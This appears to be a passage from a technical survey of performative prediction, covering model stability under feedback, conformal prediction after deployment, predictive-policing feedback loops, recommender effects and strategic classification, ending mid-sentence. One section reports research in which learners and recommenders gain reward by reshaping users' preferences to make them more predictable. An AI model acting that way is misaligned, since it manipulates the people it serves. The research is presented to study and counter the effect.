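Until recently, nearly all results on stability required a distribution map that responds weakly and smoothly to changes in the model, but many real maps don't. Schools in Wisconsin, for instance, give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and the actual graduation rate jumps at that cutoff. Strong feedback is a problem even when the map is smooth, because finding a single stable model is then PPAD-hard, which means no efficient general method is known.

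Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid both obstacles by using a mixture of models. Their result applies to any online algorithm with vanishing regret. Regret is the algorithm's total loss over T rounds minus the total loss of the best fixed model in hindsight, and it vanishes if regret/T goes to zero as T grows. Many standard algorithms have this property even against an opponent who picks the data after seeing the model. They prove, without any condition on the map, that if an operator runs such an algorithm for T rounds and then picks one of the T models at random for each use, the mixture is stable up to an error of regret/T.

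The proof relies on the algorithm choosing each model before the next data point arrives. Any difference between the loss on that point and the expected loss is therefore due to chance alone, and such differences average out over many rounds. That leaves only the average regret, which is small by assumption.

If the traffic-jam app starts with a forecast of 0 and retrains on all its past data instead of only the latest, its forecasts run 0, 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½, 3⁄7 and approach ½. Jams then occur on about half the days, and no fixed forecast would have done better on those days.

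The conditions in earlier theory also became harder to satisfy as more organizations made predictions about the same people. One condition requires the square root of the sum of the forecasters' squared εβ/γ values to be below 1, so 25 firms with a value of 0.2 each fail it. The new theorem applies to any number of firms, provided each runs an algorithm with vanishing regret.

The main difficulty is the number of deployments required, which for some losses grows as the inverse square of the permitted error. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reduces this number to roughly d·log(1/error), where d is the number of parameters, using a method in which each deployment rules out part of the remaining space of models. For ten parameters and an error of 0.001, that is about 70 deployments instead of a million, leaving out constants.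 Farina and Perdomo also prove that no method can do much better when the permitted error is small. Seventy deployments is still a lot for a company that can release a new model only a few dozen times a year, and a modern neural network, with millions of parameters or more, would need far more.

Stability guarantees less for a mixture than for a single model. No single replacement would have a lower loss on the data that the whole stable mixture produces, but any one model in the mixture may do badly on the data it produces itself. If εβ/γ is at most 1, the operator can average the parameters of the mixtures that this method finds to get a single stable model. If the ratio is above 1, the operator has to keep choosing models at random, which may be hard to defend to a regulator when the models treat the same person differently.

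### Stability as a safety claim

Suppose the fleet's cars forecast the gap that drivers behind them keep. When they expect a short gap, they brake earlier and more gently, which encourages drivers to follow more closely still. Say the average gap is 9 metres plus 0.4 times the forecast. The first forecast, from records made before the launch, is 30 metres, and the gap becomes 21. Retraining then lowers the forecast to 21, 17.4 and 16 metres, until it settles at 15. The forecast is then right on average, because the fleet's own braking has shortened the gap to match it. The model is stable and, if the scatter around the average doesn't depend on the forecast, has the lowest possible squared error. But the safety proof requires a gap of 30 metres.

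Choosing a loss that measures safety does not fix this. Suppose the loss is 1 if a data point violates the assumption A and 0 if it doesn't. The performative risk is then P(A fails), which the operator needs for the overall bound on violations. But on any fixed set of data, this loss is the same for every model, so every model counts as stable, even one that makes A fail every time. Distinguishing between the models requires comparing deployments, which means looking for the performative optimum.

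A performatively optimal model can be dangerous if its loss measures only accuracy. If heads in the coin example stands for default on a loan, the optimal model raises the default rate among applicants with X = +1 from 70% to 77%, because outcomes are easier to predict when the rate is further from 50%. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) examines the same difference between stability and optimality for forecasters rewarded according to a score. Forecasters who repeatedly adjust to the latest outcomes arrive at stable reports, whereas those who account for their own influence when maximizing the score arrive at performatively optimal ones. A more far-sighted forecaster may therefore be less honest and do more to change the outcome.

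Stability does have one use in a safety case. The operator has no reason to replace a stable model, so failure rates measured while it is in use continue to describe the system as long as people keep responding to it in the same way.

### Environments with memory

In the original theory, Perdomo and colleagues assume that the distribution map never changes, so deploying the same model at two different times must produce the same data. They also do not specify how long people take to respond. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that traffic may settle within hours of a new route recommendation, while loan applicants may need years to adapt.

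Brown, Hod and Kalemaj extended the framework to environments with memory, where a transition map takes the current model and the previous distribution and returns the next distribution. Stability now requires a distribution that stays the same under the model and a model that is best for that distribution. In the simplest version, only a fraction of people respond in each period. If a quarter of the coins respond each month, the first model raises the frequency of heads from 70% to 71% after one month, 71.8% after two and 72.3% after three, approaching 74%. A one-month trial would therefore detect only a quarter of the eventual effect.

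A more recent variant combines the response to the model with an outside influence that changes over time, such as weather on a road. Farina and Perdomo's work on online algorithms goes furthest, letting the data depend in any way on the whole history of deployed models. An algorithm with vanishing regret still produces a stable sequence, meaning that no fixed model would have had a noticeably lower average loss on the data that occurred. But this comparison holds those data fixed. If drivers have spent a year learning to follow at 15 metres, redeploying the launch model may not restore the old gap, and the sequence of models that led to this change can still count as stable.

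## Statistical guarantees for systems that shift their own data

A bound on how often the cars' forecasts are wrong would be useful even if the fleet's operator cannot predict how drivers will respond. Conformal prediction provides such a bound for almost any model. It turns each forecast into a set of possible outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The data can follow any distribution, but new cases must come from the same distribution as the old ones, and deploying a system can change that distribution.

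### How conformal prediction works

Before the launch, the operator collects 99 observations that were not used to train the model that forecasts the gap behind each car. The operator scores each observation by how many metres the actual gap fell short of the forecast, and takes the 90th smallest score, say 6 metres. From then on, when the model forecasts a gap of 30 metres, the car predicts a gap of at least 24 metres.

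This prediction is right at least 90% of the time if the new score is exchangeable with the 99 old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 scores is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and so of being at most 6 metres. In general, with m calibration scores and a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the ⌈(1 − α)(m + 1)⌉-th smallest score.

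Deployment breaks exchangeability. In the earlier example, a forecast of 30 metres shortens the average gap to 21 metres. If the gaps are normally distributed with the same scatter as before, only about 26% reach 24 metres. More data from before the launch would not help. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, prove that coverage can fall by at most the total variation distance between the calibration data and the data in use. This distance is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two distributions. Here it is about 0.66, so guaranteed coverage drops from 90% to about 24%.

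### Reweighting for the system's own choices

Sometimes the operator knows part of the shift exactly. If an old policy took some action in 10% of cases and a new one will take it in 30%, each past observation of that action should get a weight of three, the likelihood ratio between the two policies.

A complication is that the new policy usually depends on data the old one collected. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers dealt with this dependence. In 2022 Fannjiang and others studied models that learn from earlier tests and then propose new molecules to test. They called the problem feedback covariate shift, meaning that the choice of inputs depends on past data while the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. Their reweighting covered one round of proposals. In 2024 Prinster and others extended it to any data distribution,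 including data collected over many rounds. In the extended version, an observation's weight is the probability that it came last, given all the observations but not their order. Computing this exactly means summing over every possible order, and 20 observations have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders.

Those methods apply to a policy that has already been chosen. If the operator uses the estimates to choose a policy, the guarantee no longer holds, because the policy that looks safest may look that way only by chance in the calibration data. Conformal Policy Control includes the choice of policy in the calibration.

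It starts from a policy that is already safe enough. For example, the fleet's safe policy might change lanes at 10% of opportunities, and 12% of those changes might force another driver to brake hard. Hard braking would then occur at 1.2% of opportunities, below the 4% the operator will tolerate. A new policy, optimized for speed, changes lanes at 60% of opportunities, which would raise the rate to 7.2% if the same share of changes forced hard braking.

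The next step is to cap the likelihood ratio. For a cap β, the constrained policy takes action a in situation x with a probability proportional to

min(π_new(a | x), β · π_safe(a | x)).

With β = 2, this gives 0.2 for changing lanes and 0.4 for staying, so the cars change lanes at a third of opportunities and cause hard braking at 4% of them. A very small β gives the safe policy, and a very large β gives the new policy.

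The operator doesn't know the 12% figure and has to choose β from the safe policy's records. The operator tries candidate values of β in increasing order and reweights the records for each one. At β = 2, for instance, every past lane change counts 3.3 times and every decision to stay counts 0.74 times. The operator also adds an imaginary observation with the worst possible loss, to allow for the case nobody has seen yet. The search stops when the weighted average loss exceeds 4%, and the operator uses the last β before that.

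The cars then carry out the constrained policy by rejection sampling. Each car draws a decision from the new policy. It accepts every decision to stay but only one in three decisions to change lanes, and draws again after each rejection. Rejection sampling needs no retraining and also works for language models, which have too many possible outputs for anyone to list their probabilities.

Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most

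α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε is the average relative change in β when one calibration observation is replaced by another. With α = 0.04, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is just under 5%. But with a target of one in a million, the same ε would leave a bound of about 1%, so the method suits moderate risks better than rare accidents. The proof also requires the exact weights, whereas the software approximates them by treating all past policies as one mixture.

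The three main experiments all used moderate risks:

- **Medical answers.** This experiment tested a related method that sets a confidence threshold for keeping the claims in a language model's answers. At 20 target levels from 0.5% to 10%, the share of false claims among those kept stayed at or below the target. The method kept at least as many true claims as two alternatives did.
- **Choosing training data.** A learner started with 48 records and picked ten more, one at a time, from data on robot arms, aircraft noise or medical spending. Conformal Policy Control held the rate of forbidden picks to the 20% target while prediction errors fell. In some cases the errors were even lower than without the control.
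- **Designing sequences.** A small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols in a simulated version of protein design. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules for valid sequences. Control kept the rate near the chosen level, and with tolerances above 60% the model found slightly better sequences than it did without control, probably because it wasted fewer trials.

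The last result is good news for efficiency, but a tolerance of 60% is far from what anyone would accept on a road.

People did not respond to the system in any of these experiments. Prinster and colleagues assume that the environment is stationary, so that only the system's own choices shift the data. In the lane example, other drivers may lose patience with fleet cars that cut in more often. If 18% of lane changes then force someone to brake hard, the true rate is 6%, while the estimate from the reweighted records is still 4%. The likelihood ratio corrects for how often the fleet cars change lanes but not for how other drivers react.

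The guarantee is also only an average over possible sets of calibration data. An expected rate of 4% could mean that nine operators in ten end up with a policy at 2% and the tenth with one at 22%. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the probability δ that the chosen policy exceeds the tolerance. Its method simulates random errors to estimate how much the data might understate any candidate policy's risk, adds that margin to every estimate, and keeps only the policies that still pass. If none does, the system uses the safe policy. The method also replaces the mixture weights with a closer approximation.

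In a test on breast cancer diagnosis, the policy had to miss at most 4% of cancers, with δ = 0.1. It started with 50 samples and received 20 more per round. Over 500 runs it met the target as often as required, as it did in a test on stock investment. But the guarantee is asymptotic, so it holds only in the limit of many rounds and does not cover the first few, when data are scarcest. It also still assumes that the situations the system meets come from a fixed distribution.

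### Calibrating for the equilibrium

When people respond to the model, the operator can let the system settle before calibrating it. Mahrous and Di Pietro aim for prediction sets that keep their coverage on the data that a performatively stable model produces. In their method, the operator retrains repeatedly, averages the later models to reduce noise, deploys the average and calibrates it on fresh data.

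The sensitivity L measures feedback as the largest change in the data distribution, in total variation distance, per unit of change in the model. If the final model is within a distance e of the stable one, coverage at equilibrium is at least 1 − α − L·e.

They illustrate L with a bank that lends to everyone whose credit score, on a scale from 0 to 1, reaches a cutoff. Getting a loan changes a person's probability of default by λ, and the density of applicants is at most B at any score. Moving the cutoff affects only the people whose decision flips, so L = λB. With λ = 0.2 and B = 3, raising the cutoff from 0.60 to 0.62 flips the decision for at most 6% of applicants and shifts the data by at most 0.2 × 6% = 1.2%, which is L = 0.6 times the change in the cutoff.

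Calibration needs more data under feedback because feedback magnifies errors. If an event has probability a + Lθ when the forecast is θ, the stable forecast is a/(1 − L), so an error of δ in a becomes an error of δ/(1 − L) at equilibrium. Halving a statistical error takes four times as much data, so keeping the same accuracy takes 1/(1 − L)² times as much data as without feedback. That is 4 times at L = 0.5, 6.25 times for the bank and 100 times at L = 0.9. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. Their methods achieve this rate if the loss is smooth and strongly convex. Otherwise, the factor can rise to 1/(1 − L)³, or about 16 for the bank.

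In simulations with L between 0 and 0.7, the data requirement did grow roughly in line with 1/(1 − L)². Another simulation used public credit records to model applicants who alter their features. As the manipulation grew stronger, intervals calibrated on historical data fell well short of 90% coverage. The paper's procedure stayed close to 90%, but its intervals were much wider.

If L is 1 or more, Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that no procedure can guarantee coverage in every environment with that sensitivity, unless it can give the trivial answer that anything may happen. The proof compares two environments in which somebody forecasts an event with probability θ. The event happens with probability θ + ε in the first environment and θ − ε in the second, with both probabilities kept between ε and 1 − ε. The only stable forecast is 1 − ε in the first environment and ε in the second. Suppose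 there are 10,000 observations and ε is 0.00005. For the same forecast, the event's probability then differs between the environments by at most 1 in 10,000, which is too little to tell them apart reliably. At the stable forecasts, however, the event nearly always happens in the first environment and hardly ever in the second.

This is consistent with Perdomo's 2025 proof that forecasters can make their probabilities match observed frequencies, even within many subgroups, however strong the feedback. As Mahrous and Di Pietro point out, accurate probabilities need not give useful prediction sets. If a jam happens on half of all days, a forecast of 50% is accurate, but the only set with 90% coverage is "jam or no jam".

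### How much the threshold at L = 1 matters

The impossibility result concerns the worst-case environment, and the environment used in the proof is rather artificial. A system that started there with a forecast of 50% would move its forecast by only 0.00005 per round, even if it retrained on unlimited data. It would need about 10,000 rounds to reach the equilibrium that nobody can predict.

L also does not depend on the direction of the feedback. If a higher forecast makes the event less likely, so that its probability is a − Lθ, an error of δ shrinks to δ/(1 + L) at equilibrium. For example, forecasting a traffic delay can keep drivers away and so make the delay less likely. In such cases, strong feedback does not necessarily make the equilibrium hard to estimate.

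A more serious problem is that L depends on how one measures the distance between models. If the bank's credit scores run from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, the density of applicants falls from 3 to 0.03 and L falls from 0.6 to 0.006. The extra data requirement would seem to vanish, although nothing about the bank or its customers has changed. The factor εβ/γ in Perdomo and colleagues' theorem on retraining avoids this problem because β and γ also change with the units. A threshold of 1 for L alone is meaningful only on a suitable scale, such as the one in the proof, where the model is a probability.

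Operators must also estimate L. Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest pilot deployments, but L is a maximum over all pairs of models. A pilot shows the response only to the few models the operator tries, so it can easily underestimate L. An operator who estimates 0.8 when L is 0.9 will plan for 25 times the usual data instead of 100 times.

An operator who stops retraining may not need L. Mahrous and Di Pietro begin their proof by showing that calibrating a fixed model on fresh data from its own deployment gives the full 1 − α coverage on such data, whatever L is. L matters only for extending that coverage to an equilibrium that the system has not reached. Doing without L requires that people have finished responding to the model and don't also respond to the prediction sets.

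Coverage at equilibrium, like stability, does not imply safety. Once the fleet's forecast has settled at 15 metres, recalibrated cars would predict a gap of at least 9 metres and be right 90% of the time.

### Staying safe on the way

Mahrous and Di Pietro's bound does not cover the rounds before equilibrium, when the system may already be doing harm. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this period. Its method starts a single threshold λ at a value that is certainly safe and relaxes it step by step. For a lender, λ = 1 could mean that staff review every application, while lower values let the software approve more automatically.

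At each step, the lender collects data under the current threshold and picks the lowest new one for which

average loss + statistical margin + τ · (current threshold − new threshold) ≤ α.

The average loss is the loss the new threshold would have caused on the current data. The last term allows for applicants' responses to the change, and τ must be at least as large as the true sensitivity of the losses to the threshold. With α = 0.3, a statistical margin of 0.03 and τ = 1.38, the first step can be no larger than 0.27/1.38, or about 0.2, even if the average loss is zero. The process ends when the steps become too small to matter.

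Li and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the risk stays at or below α at every step and ends close to α, so the final threshold is not needlessly strict. Mahrous and Di Pietro object, correctly, that controlling an average loss does not in general give prediction sets with coverage. It does when the loss is 1 if the set misses the outcome and 0 otherwise, because the average loss is then the rate of misses.

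In the main experiment, simulated applicants lowered their predicted risk by 0.3 whenever that was enough for automatic approval. The loss was the share of applicants who received approval and then fell seriously behind on payments. Li and colleagues set a limit of 0.3 on the loss, with δ = 0.1 and 2,000 observations per step, and found that the sensitivity was at most 1.38. The method kept to the limit when τ was at or above the sensitivity, and also at some smaller values, such as 0.5. A real lender could not check the sensitivity this way and would have to choose τ from experience. A cautious choice means more and smaller steps.

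The theorem bounds the risk of each new threshold both on the old data, before anyone has responded, and on the new data, after everyone has. If people respond one by one, the data in between are a mixture of the two, so the average risk stays within the limit during the transition too. But the theorem assumes that everyone has responded to one threshold before the next is set. If only a quarter of applicants respond each month and the lender recalibrates monthly, three-quarters of the response to the last change is still to come at the next recalibration, and the guard term doesn't account for it.

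## Feedback loops in predictive policing and recommender systems

Retraining and recalibration need data on outcomes, and many systems record an outcome only where they have acted. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and the fleet's routing software collects speed data for a road only when it sends cars there. Training on such records can create a feedback loop, in which the system acts where past records are plentiful, collects more records there, and so becomes more likely to act there again. This can happen without anyone gaming the system. Much of the research concerns predictive policing, where software uses past crime records to choose where officers patrol.

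### An urn model of patrols

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a town with two areas, A and B, and one officer. The aim is to patrol each area in proportion to its crime. An urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for A and black for B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The model assumes that officers discover crimes at the true rate wherever they go, which is a favourable assumption for the software.

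Suppose first that both areas have the same crime rate. If the urn starts with n_A red and n_B black balls, the share of red balls converges to a random draw from the distribution Beta(n_A, n_B), whatever that crime rate is. If it starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run share between 0 and 100% is equally likely. The two areas of Oakland, California, with the most records had 609 and 379 past incidents. If the urn starts with those numbers of red and black balls, the share of red balls will very probably end within about three percentage points of its starting value, 62%, even though the crime rates are assumed to be equal.

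If the crime rates differ at all, the final result no longer depends on chance. With a rate of 10% in A and 11% in B, the share of patrols sent to B approaches 100%, although B has only 52.4% of the crime.

This theorem describes a limit, and with rates this close the urn approaches it extremely slowly. A's count grows roughly in proportion to B's count raised to the power 10/11, so B's count must grow by a factor of 9¹¹, or about 31 billion, for B's share of patrols to rise from half to 90%. Discounting old crimes speeds this up, because each new ball changes the proportions more in a smaller urn. PredPol, the best-known commercial system, gives recent crimes more weight, and Ensign and colleagues imitate this by removing each ball with a probability of 1% a day. They ran 1,000 simulations with estimated rates of drug crime for the same two areas of Oakland, where the first area should receive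 56.7% of patrols. Within 1,000 simulated days, its share approached 100%.

Residents also report crimes, and their reports arrive from both areas wherever the officer is. Let w be the weight of discovered crimes in the data and 1 − w the weight of reported ones, and let λ_A and λ_B be the crime rates. If A receives a share x of patrols, each day adds on average wλ_A·x + (1 − w)λ_A red balls and wλ_B·(1 − x) + (1 − w)λ_B black ones. The split stops changing when the share of red among the new balls is also x, which gives

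Δx² − (Δ + R)x + (1 − w)λ_A = 0,

where Δ = w(λ_B − λ_A) and R = (1 − w)(λ_A + λ_B). The solution is

x = ν − √(ν² − (1 − w)λ_A/Δ), with ν = ½ + R/(2Δ).

If the rates are 10% and 11% and w = 0.5, then Δ = 0.005, R = 0.105 and ν = 11, so x = 11 − √111 ≈ 0.464.

| Weight of discovered crimes | A's share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 0 (reports only) | 47.6%, its true share of crime |
| 0.5 | 46.4% |
| 0.9 | 37.6% |
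| 0.99 | 9.0% |
| 1 (discoveries only) | 0% |

Reports therefore hold the loop in check quite well until discovered crimes dominate the data.

### Correcting the records

If officers go to A on 90% of days and to B on the rest, they will discover nine times as many crimes in A, even if the two areas have the same crime rate. Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding some of the discovered crimes. If officers go to A with probability x, a crime discovered there enters the data with probability 1 − x, and one discovered in B with probability x. Crimes from A then enter the data at the rate x·λ_A·(1 − x) and crimes from B at (1 − x)·λ_B·x, where λ_A and λ_B are the areas' crime rates. The factor x(1 − x) is the same in both, so crimes from the two areas enter the data in the ratio λ_A to λ_B.

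This is close to the reweighting by likelihood ratios in conformal prediction, except that it discards records instead of weighting them. It changes only the inputs, so a police department could apply it without access to the vendor's code. The price is lost data: at a split of 90 to 10, it keeps only 18% of discovered crimes. When the data also include reports, Ensign and colleagues filter only the discovered crimes, and they give full weight to reports from the area that the officer did not visit. (In the urn model the filter alone would be enough.)

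They also tried the filter on PredPol's published algorithm, in 300 simulated one-year runs. Without the filter, the split of patrols varied widely from run to run and did not approach the true ratio of crimes. With it, the split still fluctuated, but around that ratio.

The correction requires the department to know how likely it was to send a patrol to each area and which crimes its officers discovered themselves. It also assumes that officers and residents each notice and report crime equally well in both areas, and that patrols do not affect the amount of crime. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that reporting varies by area and type of crime, and that their solution might therefore fail.

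### What happened with real police data

Kristian Lum and William Isaac first demonstrated the loop with Oakland's records in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They compared the city's 2010 drug arrests with an estimate of drug use built from a national health survey and a synthetic population. Estimated use was fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income districts had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas. They then ran PredPol's algorithm on police records for every day of 2011. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about equal in the two groups.

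This first result shows only that the algorithm reproduces a bias already in the records. To study the loop, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm would have sent officers, and fed the larger numbers back into it. The gap between the predicted crime rates in the targeted places and elsewhere then kept growing. The 20% is an assumption, and this second result depends on it. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* points out that the result does not depend on the estimates of drug use. No officers acted on these predictions. The Markup (2021) reports that independent empirical reviews of such software are rare because the companies have not published their raw data.

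Los Angeles police tested predictive policing in a randomized trial between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers in three divisions received a map of 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. Either an algorithm or a police analyst, chosen at random, drew the map. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference between algorithm days and analyst days in the proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested, or in the total number of arrests in each division. Inside the boxes, however, police made roughly twice as many arrests on algorithm days as on analyst days. Brantingham and Mohler had helped develop the algorithm.

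| Division | Arrests in boxes: analyst's map | Arrests in boxes: algorithm's map | Arrests per 100 reported crimes: analyst's map | Arrests per 100 reported crimes: algorithm's map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

The algorithm's boxes also contained about twice as many reported crimes, which accounts for the extra arrests. The trial provides fair evidence that the algorithm's maps did not change the racial mix of arrests, but little about feedback. The algorithm used reported burglaries and car thefts, so the extra arrests never entered its data, and Brantingham and colleagues did not examine whether patrols became more concentrated over time. They warn that the results may not hold for software that uses data on arrests or on crimes where officers have more discretion.

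### Patrols that change the crime rate

The urn model leaves out deterrence. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, measured deterrence in a large American jurisdiction that used PredPol. On 20 November 2019, the police added residential and commercial burglary to the five types of incident used to produce the daily maps, which moved some of the boxes marked for patrol. The software kept calculating the old boxes but stopped sending them to officers. Jabri could therefore compare similar boxes with and without instructions to patrol, using about 2.35 million observations, each covering one box during one shift.

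Instructions to patrol reduced serious property and violent crime by 2.9 incidents per 1,000 observations, about 30% of the average of 9.3. Crime did not move to the neighbouring boxes. Calls about gunshots rose by 0.5 to 0.6 per 1,000, a large increase on an average of 0.49, and recorded traffic incidents probably rose too. Arrests for traffic incidents and serious violence shifted disproportionately towards Black people. The estimates are imprecise. For example, the 95% interval for the fall in serious crime runs from almost zero to nearly 6 per 1,000. Jabri had no data on where officers actually went.

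The direction of the loop therefore depends on the type of crime. If patrols lead to more reports of gunshots, the next forecast is higher and the patrols return. If patrols deter burglary, the next forecast is lower and they move elsewhere. Deterrence spreads patrols out, but it also makes the records misleading. Suppose two areas are equally dangerous and a patrol prevents 30% of the crime in one of them. That area will look 30% safer in the records. Ensign and colleagues' filter cannot correct this because it can only discard surplus records, not add records of the crimes the patrol prevented.

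Other evidence of deterrence is weaker. The National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025) describes a randomized experiment in Philadelphia in which marked police cars in predicted areas reduced property crime by 31%. But that was only three fewer crimes in three months, and violent crime did not change. According to the same proceedings, many early programmes have ended or changed their design, while predictive analytics have become common in everyday police systems.

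Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, examined whether older methods avoid the loop. They simulated 300 days in Baltimore with PredPol and with hot-spot policing, which sends officers to the places where recorded crimes are densest. They ran each of eight settings 20 times, varying the number of officers (40 or 400), whether residents reported crimes, and whether the data covered all crimes or only aggravated assaults. An officer had a 50% chance of detecting any given crime in the same neighbourhood, and detected crimes fed into the next day's forecast.

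PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. In five, it also had the smallest gap between the average police presence in Black and white neighbourhoods. But its patrols became more unevenly spread across neighbourhoods in all eight settings, compared with six for hot-spot policing based on a month of data and three for hot-spot policing based on a year. Patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods when PredPol used only aggravated assaults, and towards white ones in most settings when it used all crimes.

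Oakland's pattern is therefore not a general rule, so a city would need to run such a simulation on its own data. Semsar and colleagues treat the recorded crimes as complete, so their method cannot reveal bias in the records. Their simulation also assumes that patrols do not deter crime. In an earlier simulation of Bogotá that they describe, using crimes reported by victims did not solve the problem of biased records, because the software predicted fewer hot spots in districts where victims were less likely to report.

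### Recommendations and the next training data

Recommender systems, which choose products, songs or posts to show people, have a similar gap in their data. People choose partly from what they are shown, so an item the system never recommends gets few clicks, and the next model has little evidence that anyone wants it. The distortion can also spread to other systems. Google Flu Trends estimated flu outbreaks from internet searches, and from 2011 to 2014 it consistently predicted too many cases. Lum and Isaac recount that many people blame Google's own search suggestions, which had begun to offer flu-related queries to people who did not have flu.

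Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, used the purchase records of 2,191 Amazon customers to simulate two years of shopping. For each purchase, a simulated customer either picked from 20 recommended items, with a probability called the adoption rate, or chose independently. The recommender retrained every month on the resulting purchases.

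At full adoption, customers spread their purchases more evenly over the items they bought than at zero adoption. Their average Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, was 11% to 35% lower, depending on the recommender. But across all customers, most recommenders concentrated sales on a few popular items, and collective diversity fell by as much as 28%. One recommender, LightGCN, offered only the 20 most popular items, and the average overlap between two customers' purchases more than doubled.

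In a follow-up, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (2026), the researchers added music-listening records from Last.fm and tracked these measures month by month. Individual diversity now fell over time at every adoption rate, and a higher rate mainly changed the starting level. They conclude that the apparent gain in individual diversity comes from comparing only the end points. But diversity fell along a similar curve even at an adoption rate of zero, where nobody follows a recommendation. The decline therefore seems to come largely from how the researchers modelled independent choice. In their model, 40% of the items a customer considers are the ones that customer already buys most.

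Experiments on live platforms also give mixed results. Barlacchi and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Lee and Hosanagar at an online retailer, in which recommendations made individual purchases more diverse but total sales less diverse, as in the first simulation. They also cite a 2020 field experiment on Spotify that points to less diverse listening, and a large 2023 experiment that found no short-term effect of filter bubbles on political attitudes. These experiments involved real people but were mostly short, so they could easily miss an effect that builds up over many rounds of retraining.

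### When a learner gains by changing its users

A recommender may narrow people's tastes by accident, but its training can also reward it for doing so. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out that a recommender can become more accurate either by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. Training that considers only the current error usually hides the second way from the learner. They built simple tests to find out when training reveals it.

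In one test, a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward also depends on its own previous choice.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last time** | −½ | −1 |
| **Cooperated last time** | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now but reduces the next round's reward by a full point. A learner trained only on its present reward should therefore always defect. If it cooperates, it is giving up reward now to improve its future conditions, much as a recommender might shape its users to make them more predictable later.

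Ordinary training passed the test, but population-based training often failed. This method trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Learners that consistently cooperate earn 0 per round and those that consistently defect earn −½, so the copying favours cooperators, even though each learner trains only on its present reward. Even without copying, Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed in three of five runs. Because it usually repeated its last action, its estimate of the value of cooperating now included the benefit of having cooperated before. A company that gives each version of a recommender its own group of users, and keeps the version with the best figures, may be making the same kind of selection by hand.

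Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which seeing an article increases a reader's interest in its topic, and readers use the service less if its articles don't interest them. Population-based training reached high accuracy sooner, but it changed readers' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the readers were typically all of one type. A recommender at that point may well be performatively stable, because retraining it on the remaining readers would change little.

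Their remedy is to rotate learners among several copies of the environment, so that no learner benefits from its own influence. In the simple tests, rotation brought cooperation down to nearly normal levels, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and very frequent copying. Rotation did not work well in the news simulation.

Some platforms now train recommenders to maximize engagement over long periods, which exposes the incentive directly. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose to estimate before launch how a recommender would shift people's preferences, and to penalize unwanted shifts. They represent a user's preferences at time t as a vector u_t and the chosen item as a vector x_t, so that the value of the item to the user is x_t·u_t. A model trained on past interactions predicts how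 preferences would develop under the new recommender. The researchers then compare these preferences with a baseline that they consider safe, such as the preferences the same user would develop if the recommendations were random. The penalty is the expected value of

Σ (x_t·u_t − x_t·u_t^safe).

An article adds 0.5 to the penalty if it is worth 0.9 to a reader the recommender has shaped but would be worth 0.4 to the same reader under the baseline.

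In tests on simulated users, the long-term recommender drove preferences towards a single point. A short-sighted recommender did the same to a lesser degree, so removing the long-term incentive was not enough to prevent the shift. On the researchers' measure of safety, the long-term recommender scored 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which scored 40% worse than the penalized version. The penalized version did better partly because its training optimized the same kind of measure.

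The two groups have different aims. Krueger and colleagues would often rather remove the incentive to change preferences than add one to preserve them, because people also change their minds for good reasons, such as hearing a sound argument. Carroll and colleagues partly meet this objection by using a baseline that changes over time. They admit that any list of safe shifts will be incomplete, so the penalty will also discourage some harmless recommenders. Their user model must also use data collected under earlier recommenders to predict how people would respond to one that nobody has deployed.

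## People who adapt to a decision rule

A recommender usually changes its users without their intending it, but someone who applies for a loan, a job or a school place can deliberately change what the institution sees. The number of books in a home correlates strongly with a child's success at school, so a school might use it to select pupils. Parents who found out could fill an attic with books that nobody reads. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce a game between an institution that publishes a decision rule and the people who respond to it.

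### The best response

The institution moves first and publishes a rule f, which gives each person with features x either +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Each person can then change x to some other y at a cost c(x, y). The best response is the choice that leaves the person best off:

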